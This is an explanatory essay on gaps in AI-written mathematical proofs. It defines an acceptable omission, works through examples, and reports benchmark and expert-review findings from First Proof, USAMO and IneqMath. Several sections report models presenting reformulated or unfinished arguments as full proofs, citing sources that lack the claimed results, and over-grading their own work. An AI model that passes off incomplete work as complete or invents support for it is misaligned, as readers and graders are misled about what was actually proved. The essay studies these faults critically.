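# Why language models skip crucial steps in mathematical proofs, and what prompt wording can do about it

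## What is a gap in a proof, and when is leaving something out acceptable?

A mathematical proof derives a statement from premises by deduction alone, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the statement. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs in the same prose that mathematicians use, and some of these proofs settle very old questions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, many mathematicians regard the hypothesis as the most important problem in their subject.

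Model-written proofs nevertheless tend to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and hurry past the hardest steps. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in late May and early June 2026 and had expert mathematicians grade the results. The experts repeatedly complained of this pattern in their reports. Sometimes the solutions supported the hardest steps only with an appeal to "standard arguments".

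Mathematicians constantly leave out steps, and a proof that included every one would be nearly unreadable, so an omission is not in itself a fault. A useful definition of a gap therefore has to distinguish omitted steps that a reader can fill in from those a reader can't.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof exactly, as a sequence of formal statements in which each statement A either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, B and "B implies A" (restated in Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Checking such a sequence requires no understanding of what it is about. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) stresses that this is also true of today's formal proofs, because the rules are finite in number and explicit, so a machine can always decide whether each application is correct. Programs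 that do this checking are called proof assistants, and the most popular is Lean. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every inference obeys the rules.

Mathematicians rarely publish fully formal proofs. Nesterov knows of none who has submitted an article that kept strictly to Hilbert's system. Ordinary proofs combine prose and symbols, and they have no fixed list of permitted steps. They may also leave assumptions unstated. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018) describes the convention that the reader must identify those assumptions and fill in what is missing.

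*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives an example of a step that people see at once but that takes a proof by contradiction in Lean: a + √b = 2 + √22 implies a = 2 and b = 22. The inference is sound if a and b are whole numbers, because if a were not 2, squaring both sides of √b = (2 − a) + √22 would make √22 rational, which it is not. For arbitrary real numbers the inference is false, since a = 0 and b = (2 + √22)² also satisfy the equation. A reader who has the whole-number condition in mind fills in this argument without noticing, so even a harmless omission can depend on a hypothesis.

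How much an author may omit depends on the reader. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston recalls presenting a long proof to a mixed audience. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists, but analysts would have needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow. For other parts, the analysts were the ones who needed only two minutes. Thurston also describes a graduate student's early suspicion of results that everybody quoted and nobody proved. When asked, colleagues could explain the argument or point to someone who could, which is what makes leaving out the proofs acceptable.

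### A definition and a test

*Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (Hamami, 2014) shows why it is hard to define a gap by comparison with formal proof. If a gap is any step for which the author has not written out a formal derivation, then almost every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians accept as complete. If a gap is instead a step for which no formal derivation exists, then the definition misses even obvious gaps. For example, the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, has a formal proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, so a one-line "proof" that jumped from the axioms straight to the theorem would contain no gap under this definition.

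A compromise definition would require that someone could *routinely* turn the step into a formal derivation. Hamami thinks this is closer to what defenders of formal rigour mean, but finds no precise meaning for "routinely", because in 2014 formalising an ordinary proof was almost never routine. De Toffoli and Duede now describe a tsunami of AI-generated formalisations, which weakens that observation. The definition still has a problem, though, because a step that is routine for a machine may be opaque to the person reading the proof.

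A gap is a step that the writer asserts without an argument and for which the intended reader could not supply one. A load-bearing step is one that the conclusion needs in order to follow. Omitting an argument is acceptable if the step is true and the intended reader could supply the argument. Strictly speaking, the condition about the reader is enough, because nobody can supply a valid argument for a false step. In practice, people judge whether the reader could supply the argument by how familiar the step feels, without writing anything down. A false step can feel very familiar, so it helps to ask separately whether the step is true.

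*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test in its instructions for a model that searches proofs for errors. The model is told to flag a missing justification when the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. It is told to ignore routine algebra, well-known theorems used without proof, and mistakes in side remarks. Applying a theorem without verifying its hypotheses counts as an error.

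The most direct way to apply the test is to try to write the missing argument. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which a checker expands each step into a finer derivation that ends in the same assertion, and treats the step as suspect if no valid expansion turns up. A failed attempt does not prove there is a gap, since it may reflect only the checker's weakness.

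Human proofs do not pass this test at every step. The philosopher Don Fallis, whose classification Hamami sets out, uses "gap" in a wider sense. He distinguishes steps that an author worked out but omitted to save the reader's time from steps that the author never checked. Some published proofs even contain steps that no mathematician has ever checked. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) reports interviews with eight mathematicians, which suggest that such steps are "quite innocent", presumably because experienced authors skip the checking only where the same kind of step has worked many times before. Eight interviews are weak evidence, and there are notorious exceptions. One is Shinichi Mochizuki's announced proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix dispute the proof, and as of 2022 Mochizuki's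 lengthy replies had not convinced them or much of the profession.

### An example: convergence without convergence of the means

Let U be a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each positive integer n, let X_n equal n when U is below 1/n, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof needs the limit of the means of X_n and contains the sentence "X_n converges to 0, hence the means converge to 0 by a standard argument."

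X_n does converge to 0. If U = 0.2, then X_1 to X_4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, because 0.2 is less than 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. From n = 5 onwards, 0.2 is no longer less than 1/n, so X_n is 0. A smaller value of U only delays the drop to 0.

The means behave differently. X_n takes the value n with probability 1/n, so

mean of X_n = n × 1/n + 0 × (1 − 1/n) = 1

for every n. At n = 1000 the variable is zero 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1%, where it equals 1000, is enough to keep the mean at 1. The means converge to 1, and the sentence in the proof is false.

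It reads smoothly because a standard argument of this kind exists. The dominated convergence theorem states that if X_n converges to X, and if some single variable Y with a finite mean satisfies |X_n| ≤ Y for every n, then the means of X_n converge to the mean of X. The sentence uses the theorem's conclusion but omits the condition about Y. In this example no such Y exists. For a given U, Y must be at least as large as the largest value the sequence reaches. That value is k when U is at least 1/(k+1) and below 1/k. This range of U has length 1/(k(k+1)), so it contributes at least 1/(k+1) to the mean of Y. Summing these contributions over all k gives at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

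If the value n is replaced by √n and nothing else changes, X_n still converges to 0, but it never exceeds 1/√U, which has mean 2. The theorem therefore applies, and the means, which equal 1/√n, now tend to 0. A reader who knows the theorem can find the bound quickly, so the omission in the same sentence is acceptable for that reader. It might not be acceptable in a homework exercise on dominated convergence, where the bound is the point. The phrase "by a standard argument" doesn't distinguish the two cases, so one has to check whether the variables are dominated by a variable with finite mean or satisfy a weaker condition such as uniform integrability, which limits how much of the mean can come from rare large values.

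The false sentence invalidates the proof only if the proof depends on it. If later steps use the limit of the means, the conclusion is unsupported. The same sentence in a closing remark would still be false, but it would not affect the proof of the theorem.

### Models, answers and graders

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model, typically the problem and any instructions on how to answer it. The model extends that text piece by piece. Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. An argument that appears only in the trace does not close a gap in the proof, because the reader of the proof does not have the trace. Several of the systems in First Proof were harnesses, meaning code that calls publicly available models. A harness may call a model many times on one problem to draft, check and revise.

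Researchers score the output in two ways. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the last number or expression is right. In a typical case, *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) grades all three of its benchmarks by comparing the final answer with a stored one and ignoring the explanation. Proof accuracy is the share of problems on which the whole written argument is correct and complete. The two measures can give very different results. In the √n version of the example, a model that checks for a bound and a model that never checks both answer 0, so both get full marks for the answer. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports solutions from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, that reach the correct answer without justifying it.

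Judging a whole argument takes a reader who can follow it, such as a human expert acting as a referee. First Proof recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and sent every solution to two or three of them, with each AI system's identity hidden behind an animal name. The referees graded a solution as "essentially flawless", needing minor revisions (a few readily corrected errors), needing major revisions (a flaw that takes significant work to address), or rejected. The top two grades counted as a pass. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, told its human graders to assess a proof's logic rather than its likeness to a reference solution, and used a third expert to settle disagreements. Proof accuracy always depends on such grading rules. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling First Proof's second and third batches into one success rate, because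 both the problems and the scoring rubric changed between them.

Referees are scarce and expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that grades the proof. Nie and colleagues found that such a judge does better with a specific question than with a general one. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b solutions to First Proof problems and asked either whether a whole solution was valid or whether one alleged error was real and serious. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The two scores are not fully comparable, because humans labelled the solutions and a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the errors.

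Human labels can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined 200 solutions by three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Expert annotators had accepted 42 of the solutions as fully correct, but the re-examination overturned five of those judgments. One of the five solutions concerned an ant that walks along the edges of a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The model asserted that every cut must then run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. A counterexample is a square with one rectangle filling its top half and two side by side in the bottom half. The vertical cut stops at the middle of the square, where only the two lower rectangles have a corner. The rest of the solution relied on the false claim, since it counted the ant's moves strip by strip.

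## What forms do the missing steps take?

People who already know how a proof goes are well placed to see what a model has left out. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested two of the strongest public models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, on ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains the human solutions and each contributor's comments on the best model answers. These questions were the first batch of the First Proof project, which did not yet have referees or grades.

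Both prompts asked for "a rigorous and complete answer", so the faults appeared despite a rigour instruction (wording that tells a model to justify its steps). In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Tamara Kolda, who contributed the tenth problem, says the models solved two of the ten. Newer models have replaced both, so the comments are more useful as a catalogue of faults than as a measure of how often models fail.

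Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, drew four patterns from the comments:

- invented citations;
- premise smuggling, in which a model states a non-trivial claim that the proof depends on as if it were background knowledge;
- silent reformulation, in which a model proves a different statement and presents it as the one asked;
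- local steps that the proof never shows to fit together.

### A false premise stated as background knowledge

Martin Hairer's question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory. Each draw from it is a random field, roughly like an extremely jagged temperature map of a three-dimensional box. Hairer asks whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ that is not zero everywhere to every draw gives a distribution equivalent to the original, meaning that the two agree on which events have probability zero.

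For ordinary random numbers, a shifted distribution may or may not be equivalent to the original. A bell curve shifted by one unit is still equivalent, because both curves spread over the whole number line. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then shifted by 2 always lands between 2 and 3, where the original never does. Mathematicians call two such distributions mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that the Φ⁴₃ measure and its shift are mutually singular, so they are not equivalent.

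In some tests the model answered yes. Hairer reports that it took as a premise that the Φ⁴₃ measure, μ, is equivalent to a simpler distribution called the free field, ν. Smooth shifts do leave ν equivalent to itself. With T for the shift and ~ for equivalence, the premise μ ~ ν therefore gives

Tμ ~ Tν ~ ν ~ μ.

The deduction is correct, but the premise is false in three dimensions, where μ and ν are mutually singular. The premise is true in two dimensions, which may be why it sounds familiar. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee later asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, the same question. One of its answers stated the equivalence and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." It gave no proof or citation.

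Banerjee and Bhattacharjee overstate slightly when they describe the premise as precisely what the question probes. Equivalence under shifts is weaker than equivalence to the free field, so refuting the premise would show that the proof had failed but not that its answer was wrong. Hairer and Peroni settle the question by examining the fields at finite resolution N. They combine the cube of the field with a correction term and divide by (log N)^γ, with γ between 1/2 and 1. As N grows, the result tends to zero for almost every unshifted field. Shifting the field adds a term 9c_Nψ, where c_N grows at least as fast as log N, so the result diverges for shifted fields.

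A proof that reaches the right answer can also have a gap here. Hairer describes the tempting shortcut of writing down a formal density for the shifted measure, noticing that one term diverges, and concluding that the measures are singular. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because a sequence of distributions can converge to an ordinary limit while the formulas for their densities diverge.

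### Citations that do not support the claim

The clearest fabricated citations came in answers to Andrew Blumberg's question in algebraic topology. Several runs cited lemmas from the work of Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not appear there, and one run credited the result to a paper that does not exist. A reader can in principle catch these fabrications by looking up the source.

A real source that lacks the promised argument is harder to catch. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted a note that Hairer had posted online and claimed that it contained a detailed proof, when it contained only a very short sketch. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble with newer models, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, while building a harness for research problems. Without a dedicated checking step, a "high percentage" of the citations (they give no figure) contained errors, such as a wrong attribution or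 a source without the claimed statement. Abouzaid and colleagues also report citations to sources that lack the claimed results in First Proof's second batch.

Even a proof that cites the right source can omit the key argument. On a research-level problem in *QEDBENCH*, Gemini 3.0 Pro found the correct reference and summarised it plausibly, but did not explain its core idea. The human grader wrote that this should not count as a proof, yet gave it half marks because the problem was so hard.

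An invented citation can also be a smuggled premise, as one answer to Paul Nelson's question shows. In the best attempt, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly reduced the problem to finding a function V for which a certain integral is not zero. Nelson calls this the key point. The model then tried to choose V so that the integrand was constant wherever it was not zero, and cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result" to show that such a V exists. The property claimed in that result never holds. In the simplest case, the integral is a Gauss sum, which adds complex numbers pointing in different directions, and proving that they do not cancel takes a real argument. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee count this error as an invented citation, but it fits their definition of premise smuggling equally well.

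### Proofs of a different statement

Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that hops at random among states, whose long-run share of time in each state matches a given target distribution. Complicated polynomials define the target, and she ruled out chains that use those polynomials to set the hopping probabilities. The models' best answer used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for building a chain with any target distribution π. In its simplest form, the chain proposes a move from state a to state b and accepts it with probability min(1, π(b)/π(a)). If two states have target probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the chain accepts every move to the more likely state and half of the moves back. The flows in the two directions, 1/3 × 1 and 2/3 × 1/2, are then equal.

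The algorithm produces a chain with the right long-run proportions, but it takes the target as an input, which Williams had excluded. Sometimes the models replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which made the input harder to recognize but still relied on it. In other runs they switched to a related family of polynomials, for which Williams and two co-authors had already published a solution.

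The change can be as small as the order of two phrases. Nelson asked for one object that works for all representations of a certain kind, but in some attempts the model built a different object for each representation. That problem is easier, and it already had a well-known solution. An and colleagues saw other changes, including stronger assumptions, weaker conclusions and special cases presented as the full theorem.

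A proof of a changed statement may have no gap in itself, but it lacks an argument that the changed statement implies the original one, and usually no such argument exists. Whether the response states the change makes a large difference to the reader. In some of Nelson's runs, the model wrote that it had solved a weaker problem. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer Daniel Spielman's question about graphs and gave a correct but limited result instead. Gemini presented its answer to the same question as a full proof, but ended with a very vague explanation, which Spielman thinks is unlikely to lead to a correct proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee classify both replies as "vague completion", although only Gemini presented an unfinished argument as a proof.

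### Local steps that do not fit together

Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether a surface in four-dimensional space, built from flat faces with four meeting at every corner, can always be smoothed while preserving a certain geometric condition. The two best answers showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as the human solution. They then had to join the smoothed pieces.

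A Möbius strip shows why joining local results into a global one needs its own argument. One side of any short stretch can be painted red and the other blue, but the half-twist prevents the colours from matching all the way round.

Abouzaid knew both answers must contain a gap before locating it, because they moved each corner and each edge into a standard position without discussing whether those choices were compatible. One answer stated that the edges and corners have disjoint neighbourhoods, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. In the other, smoothing the corners changed the shape near the edges, so the next move no longer applied there. Abouzaid thinks both answers can be repaired, but only with significant computation that the human proof mostly avoids.

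### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee next looked for invented citations and smuggled premises in new proofs. They gave the questions by Hairer, Nelson and Blumberg to Gemini 2.5 Flash three times each, using one of First Proof's prompts word for word. One run hit a usage limit, which left eight proofs. None was correct. The model answered yes to Hairer's question all three times, when the correct answer is no, and no to Nelson's both times, when the correct answer is yes. Its three attempts at Blumberg's question were substantively wrong or incomplete. The auditors read the proofs by hand and found at least one smuggled premise in each.

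The auditors did not confirm any fabricated citations. Their program extracted 22 references, matched 16 to papers in an online archive and left six undecided. It counted a shared surname as a match, and in one case it paired a work on representation theory with a paper about gravitational waves. The audit therefore does not rule out fabrication, but it does show that checking citations would have missed the faults the auditors found by hand.

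An automatic detector for smuggled premises first searches for phrases such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "well-known" and "clearly". A model judge then reads each matching sentence with some surrounding text and confirms a smuggled premise if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and the excerpt contains no proof or citation for it. The search found six sentences, of which the judge confirmed five and crashed on the other. The hand audit also confirmed all five, but they came from only four of the eight proofs.

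The other four proofs relied on unjustified premises without using any of these phrases. (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee write in their abstract that all eight use such wording, but their proof-by-proof account contradicts this.) One answer to Hairer's question expanded powers of the shifted field by a binomial formula, as in ordinary algebra. But in three dimensions the cube of the field needs an extra correction, and shifting the field changes that correction by the term 9c_Nψ, which decides the question. An answer to Nelson's question applied a real theorem about integrals but ignored an added "twist" in the question's integrand. Two answers to Blumberg's question applied established results in a more general setting without proving them there.

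A citation check confirms only that a theorem exists, and a phrase search flags only sentences that contain a warning phrase. "By the dominated convergence theorem, the means converge" would pass both, even when no dominating variable exists. To catch it, a checker has to verify that each hypothesis of the theorem holds in the proof, which takes mathematical reasoning. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that this hypothesis check would have caught three of the four missed proofs. It would probably have missed the binomial formula, which the proof did not introduce as a named theorem.

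Stronger models make this mistake too. Some answers to Shmuel Weinberger's question in First Proof assumed that if one space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic (a number that describes a space's overall shape) is twice as large. This holds for finite spaces, but Weinberger gives an infinite example in which both spaces have Euler characteristic 1. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* examines another flawed proof for the same question, produced by a research system called Aletheia. The proof's fatal error concerns "multiplicity". A checker that used GPT-5.4 rejected the proof in nine runs out of ten, although it had difficulty pinpointing why the claim was false.

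The eight-proof audit is very weak evidence of how often any of this happens. If 70% of such proofs contained a smuggled premise, all eight would still contain one about once in 17 tries, and these eight were not independent, since they covered only three questions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose those questions because earlier comments had described invented citations or smuggled premises there. The hand audit had no independent second reader, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a mid-tier model. The comments on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think describe more fabrication, but the auditors acknowledge that they can't tell whether this is due to the models or the choice of questions.

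### Ten categories, and which of them are gaps

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, on 200 easier proof problems, ranging from junior high school to university level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and assigned each failed one to one or more of ten categories. Logic violation, hidden assumption, vague argument and incomplete proof were the most common across the models.

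The exact shares are uncertain. Guo and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 240 answers, but only on whether the whole proof was correct. They also found the judge too strict about completeness. For example, DeepSeek-R1 proved that a number is divisible by 11 exactly when the alternating sum of its digits is, using the fact that 10^k and (−1)^k leave the same remainder on division by 11. The judge marked the proof incomplete because the problem listed only the rules for adding and subtracting remainders, although it didn't forbid other standard facts.

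Other researchers define the categories differently. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) classifies errors in proofs about route-finding algorithms. Unsupported inference was the most frequent error when models received no extra background material. The paper counts unsupported inferences as logical errors but unsupported added assumptions as hallucinations, even though both are claims without an argument.

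Distinguishing gaps from plain errors is more useful to a reader. A plain error is a stated reason or construction that is wrong, while a gap is a missing reason that the reader can't supply. A gap may also hide a false claim, as in Hairer's example. The table applies this distinction to the ten categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Gap or plain error? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic violation | An inference breaks a rule of logic or algebra | Plain error |
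| Invalid construction | The proof presents an object that cannot exist or lacks the required properties | Plain error |
| Hidden assumption | The proof uses a theorem without establishing its hypotheses | Gap, unless the reader can check them |
| Vague argument | Intuition, a picture or "obviously" replaces a reason | Gap, unless the reader can supply the reason |
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is absent, such as one direction of an "if and only if" | Gap |
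| Boundary neglect | The argument ignores endpoints or extreme cases | Gap, unless those cases are routine |
| Wrong division | The list of cases omits a possibility or contains overlaps | Gap if a case is missing |
| Over-generalisation | A few examples stand in for a proof of every case | Gap |
| Circular reasoning | The proof assumes its own conclusion | Gap, since the conclusion never gets an argument |
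| Transformation error | The proof establishes a weaker or different statement | Reformulation |

The same omission can fit either category. In one problem, X_1, X_2, … are the positive solutions of cos x = sx in increasing order, and the task is to prove that the sum of 1/(X_k X_{k+1}) tends to 2/π² as s shrinks to 0. For each fixed k, X_k approaches (2k − 1)π/2, where the cosine is zero. DeepSeek-R1 substituted these limits into the sum and obtained 2/π². It did not justify taking the limit inside the sum, although the number of terms grows as s shrinks, and the judge marked this as a hidden assumption.

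The step is valid. For k ≥ 2, X_k is always greater than (k − 3/2)π, so each term is less than 1/((k − 3/2)(k − 1/2)π²). These bounds have a finite sum, which is the domination condition the theorem needs. A specialist could find these bounds quickly, so the omission is not a gap for that reader, but a student might not find them. In borderline cases, Nie and colleagues instruct their checker to lean towards flagging a step if the proof depends on it and its justification is clearly missing.

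A single passage can also contain both an error and an omission. In another problem, x_1 < x_2 are whole numbers below −b/2, and the proof needs x_1 + x_2 < −b − 1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a whole number below −b must be at most −b − 1. This can fail when b is not whole. For example, if b = −6.4, then 6 is below −b but is not at most −b − 1, which is 5.4. The model then restated the inequality, citing the fact that x_1 and x_2 are different. This reason is valid, but the model omitted the step that shows why. Since x_1 ≤ x_2 − 1, the sum is at most 2x_2 − 1, which is less than −b − 1. Replacing the false reason with that step would make the proof correct.

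## How common are such gaps, and have they become rarer?

The best AI systems of late 2026 return far fewer failed proofs than the models of early 2025 did. The decline in gaps specifically is harder to measure, because the main studies used different problems and graders, and most of them counted proofs that failed for any reason.

### Competition problems in 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets high-school students six problems and requires full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to leading reasoning models within hours of their release and later added newer models, eleven in all. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each problem, marking every proof out of seven without seeing the reasoning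 traces.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, OpenAI's o3 9.1, and its o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The top four scores may be slightly too high, because the graders marked those proofs in a later round without full anonymity, and three of the four models came out after the problems were public.

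For each failed proof, the graders recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained. Faulty logic was the most common category, but it includes both unjustified leaps and outright fallacies, so there is no separate figure for gaps. The graders noticed that models tended to treat crucial steps as trivial, and that o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by labelling them "trivial". The models almost always presented the problem as solved, with the notable exceptions of two attempts by o3 at the same problem.

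Problem 5 shows how far apart the answer and the proof can be. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. At n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number exactly when k is even. That one line rules out every odd k, and a solver who tries a few more values of n will guess the correct answer, all even k. The hard part is to prove that an even k never fails for any n. No model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points. Petrov and colleagues report that models frequently noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted, without proof, that it always held.

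*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., June 2025) directly compared how often models reach the right answer with how often their reasoning is also sound. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new test problems written by olympiad medallists. Each asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions, so a program can check the answer. One model judge checked the answer, and four others each checked the working for one kind of fault: reliance on special cases, logical gaps, unjustified rounding or miscalculation. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it.

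An example from the training problems shows why the two scores can differ. The task is to find the largest C for which

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. If all three equal 1/2, each root is √2/2 and the sum is 3√2/2, which is the correct C. A model that tries equal values and stops there has the right answer, but it hasn't shown that unequal values never give a smaller sum. For that, one can read the roots as the lengths of three arrows, (a, 1 − b), (b, 1 − c) and (c, 1 − a). Laid end to end, the arrows are at least as long as the straight line from start to finish. With s = a + b + c, that line has length √(s² + (3 − s)²) = √(2(s − 3/2)² + 9/2), which is never less than 3√2/2.

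Across 29 models, logical gaps were the most common fault, with an average failure rate of 85.0%. OpenAI's o1 passed all five judges on only 8.0% of the problems, and including the step judges lowered some models' scores by up to 65.5 percentage points. The judge for logical gaps agreed closely with human labels on a separate set of problems, so an overly strict judge probably doesn't explain much of the high failure rate.

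Longer reasoning did not help much. When Sheng and colleagues raised o1's output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (word fragments), its score stayed at 8.0%. The newer o3 did much better, levelling off at about 31%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the 85.0% figure describes only the models of early 2025.

### First Proof's second batch, June 2026

First Proof's second batch used research problems instead, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several strong public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. Pass rates on this batch are therefore lower than one would expect on unfiltered research questions.

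Abouzaid and colleagues tested four systems without human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on the same OpenAI model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table counts the final verdicts on the four systems' 39 solutions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Model cost |
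|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of server errors. Timeouts also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its row may understate the system's ability.

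The verdicts do not separate gaps from other faults, but the editors' summaries of the referee reports allow a rough count. In at least eight of the 22 failed solutions, the decisive step was asserted without proof or supported only by a citation that did not establish it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote five of those eight, and they were its only failures. Its prompt had asked for a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement.

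On Problem 4, the model quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and credited it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. On Problem 3, it attributed two key lemmas to sources that do not state them. Even a slightly weaker form of one of these lemmas would imply a version of an open conjecture. On Problem 5, the model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of probability zero. This was the key point according to the solution itself. On Problem 10, the model cited a paper for the main technical result and gave no hint of how to apply it.

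The fifth failure, on Problem 8, is the clearest example of a proof that gives routine details but omits the central step. In ordinary three-dimensional space, each line through the origin is paired with the plane through the origin perpendicular to it. Taking perpendiculars reverses inclusion, and doing it twice restores the original. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang began with a similar reversal for a matroid, an abstract structure modelled on linear independence, and asked whether it extends to a larger family of objects called tropical linear spaces.

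Payne and Wang divided the work into three steps: realise that the answer is yes, construct the extended map, and verify that its output always belongs to the right family. Before the test, they estimated that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of completing the verification. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution was clear and covered the easy material at length. Its argument for the most crucial step was one vague paragraph that relied on standard arguments that do not suffice and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

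ProofCouncil failed on the same problem in a similar way. Its solution presented a necessary fact as known, citing one source that proves only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true. They spent a lot of time on it and came up with ideas for a proof, but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work, so the step is a gap even if the fact is true.

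The same unevenness appears in solutions that passed. All four systems solved Problem 7, but they explained standard facts at greater length than the subject requires and left out some of the less standard arguments. In a passing solution to Problem 9, the UCLA harness even justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1".

A proof with gaps could still pass. The editors told referees that a solution needed only minor revisions if a mathematician in the field could fix any error or gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. This rule resembles the test for an acceptable omission, but it also allows small mistakes.

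Later results on the same ten problems are hard to compare with these. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ten passes out of ten for a newer UCLA harness, Ansatz, but a model did the checking and one of the ten was a partial result. Model judges were very prone to overlooking gaps in 2025. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO proofs, it gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders had given them 0.9. Model judges have improved since then, but their counts still can't replace those of referees.

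### First Proof's third batch, October 2026

First Proof ran its third batch between 2 and 5 October 2026, on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Each of the five systems had 24 hours and no human input. Thirty expert reviewers met on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymous solutions, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to Jiang and colleagues, the scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. The negative scores gave systems a reason to return nothing when they had no sound proof.

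First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had answered nine of the ten problems correctly and that GPT-6 Astra, running without a harness, had answered seven. Humanize, a harness around the open-weight model Kimi K3 (which anyone can download and run), answered none correctly. Of the other two systems, MerLean and Anthropic's Siege, one answered four correctly and the other three. Siege declined five problems, so its highest possible score was five. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

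Results therefore varied enormously within a single week. Humanize's submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Using a harness did not guarantee an improvement. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's two base models, yet MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

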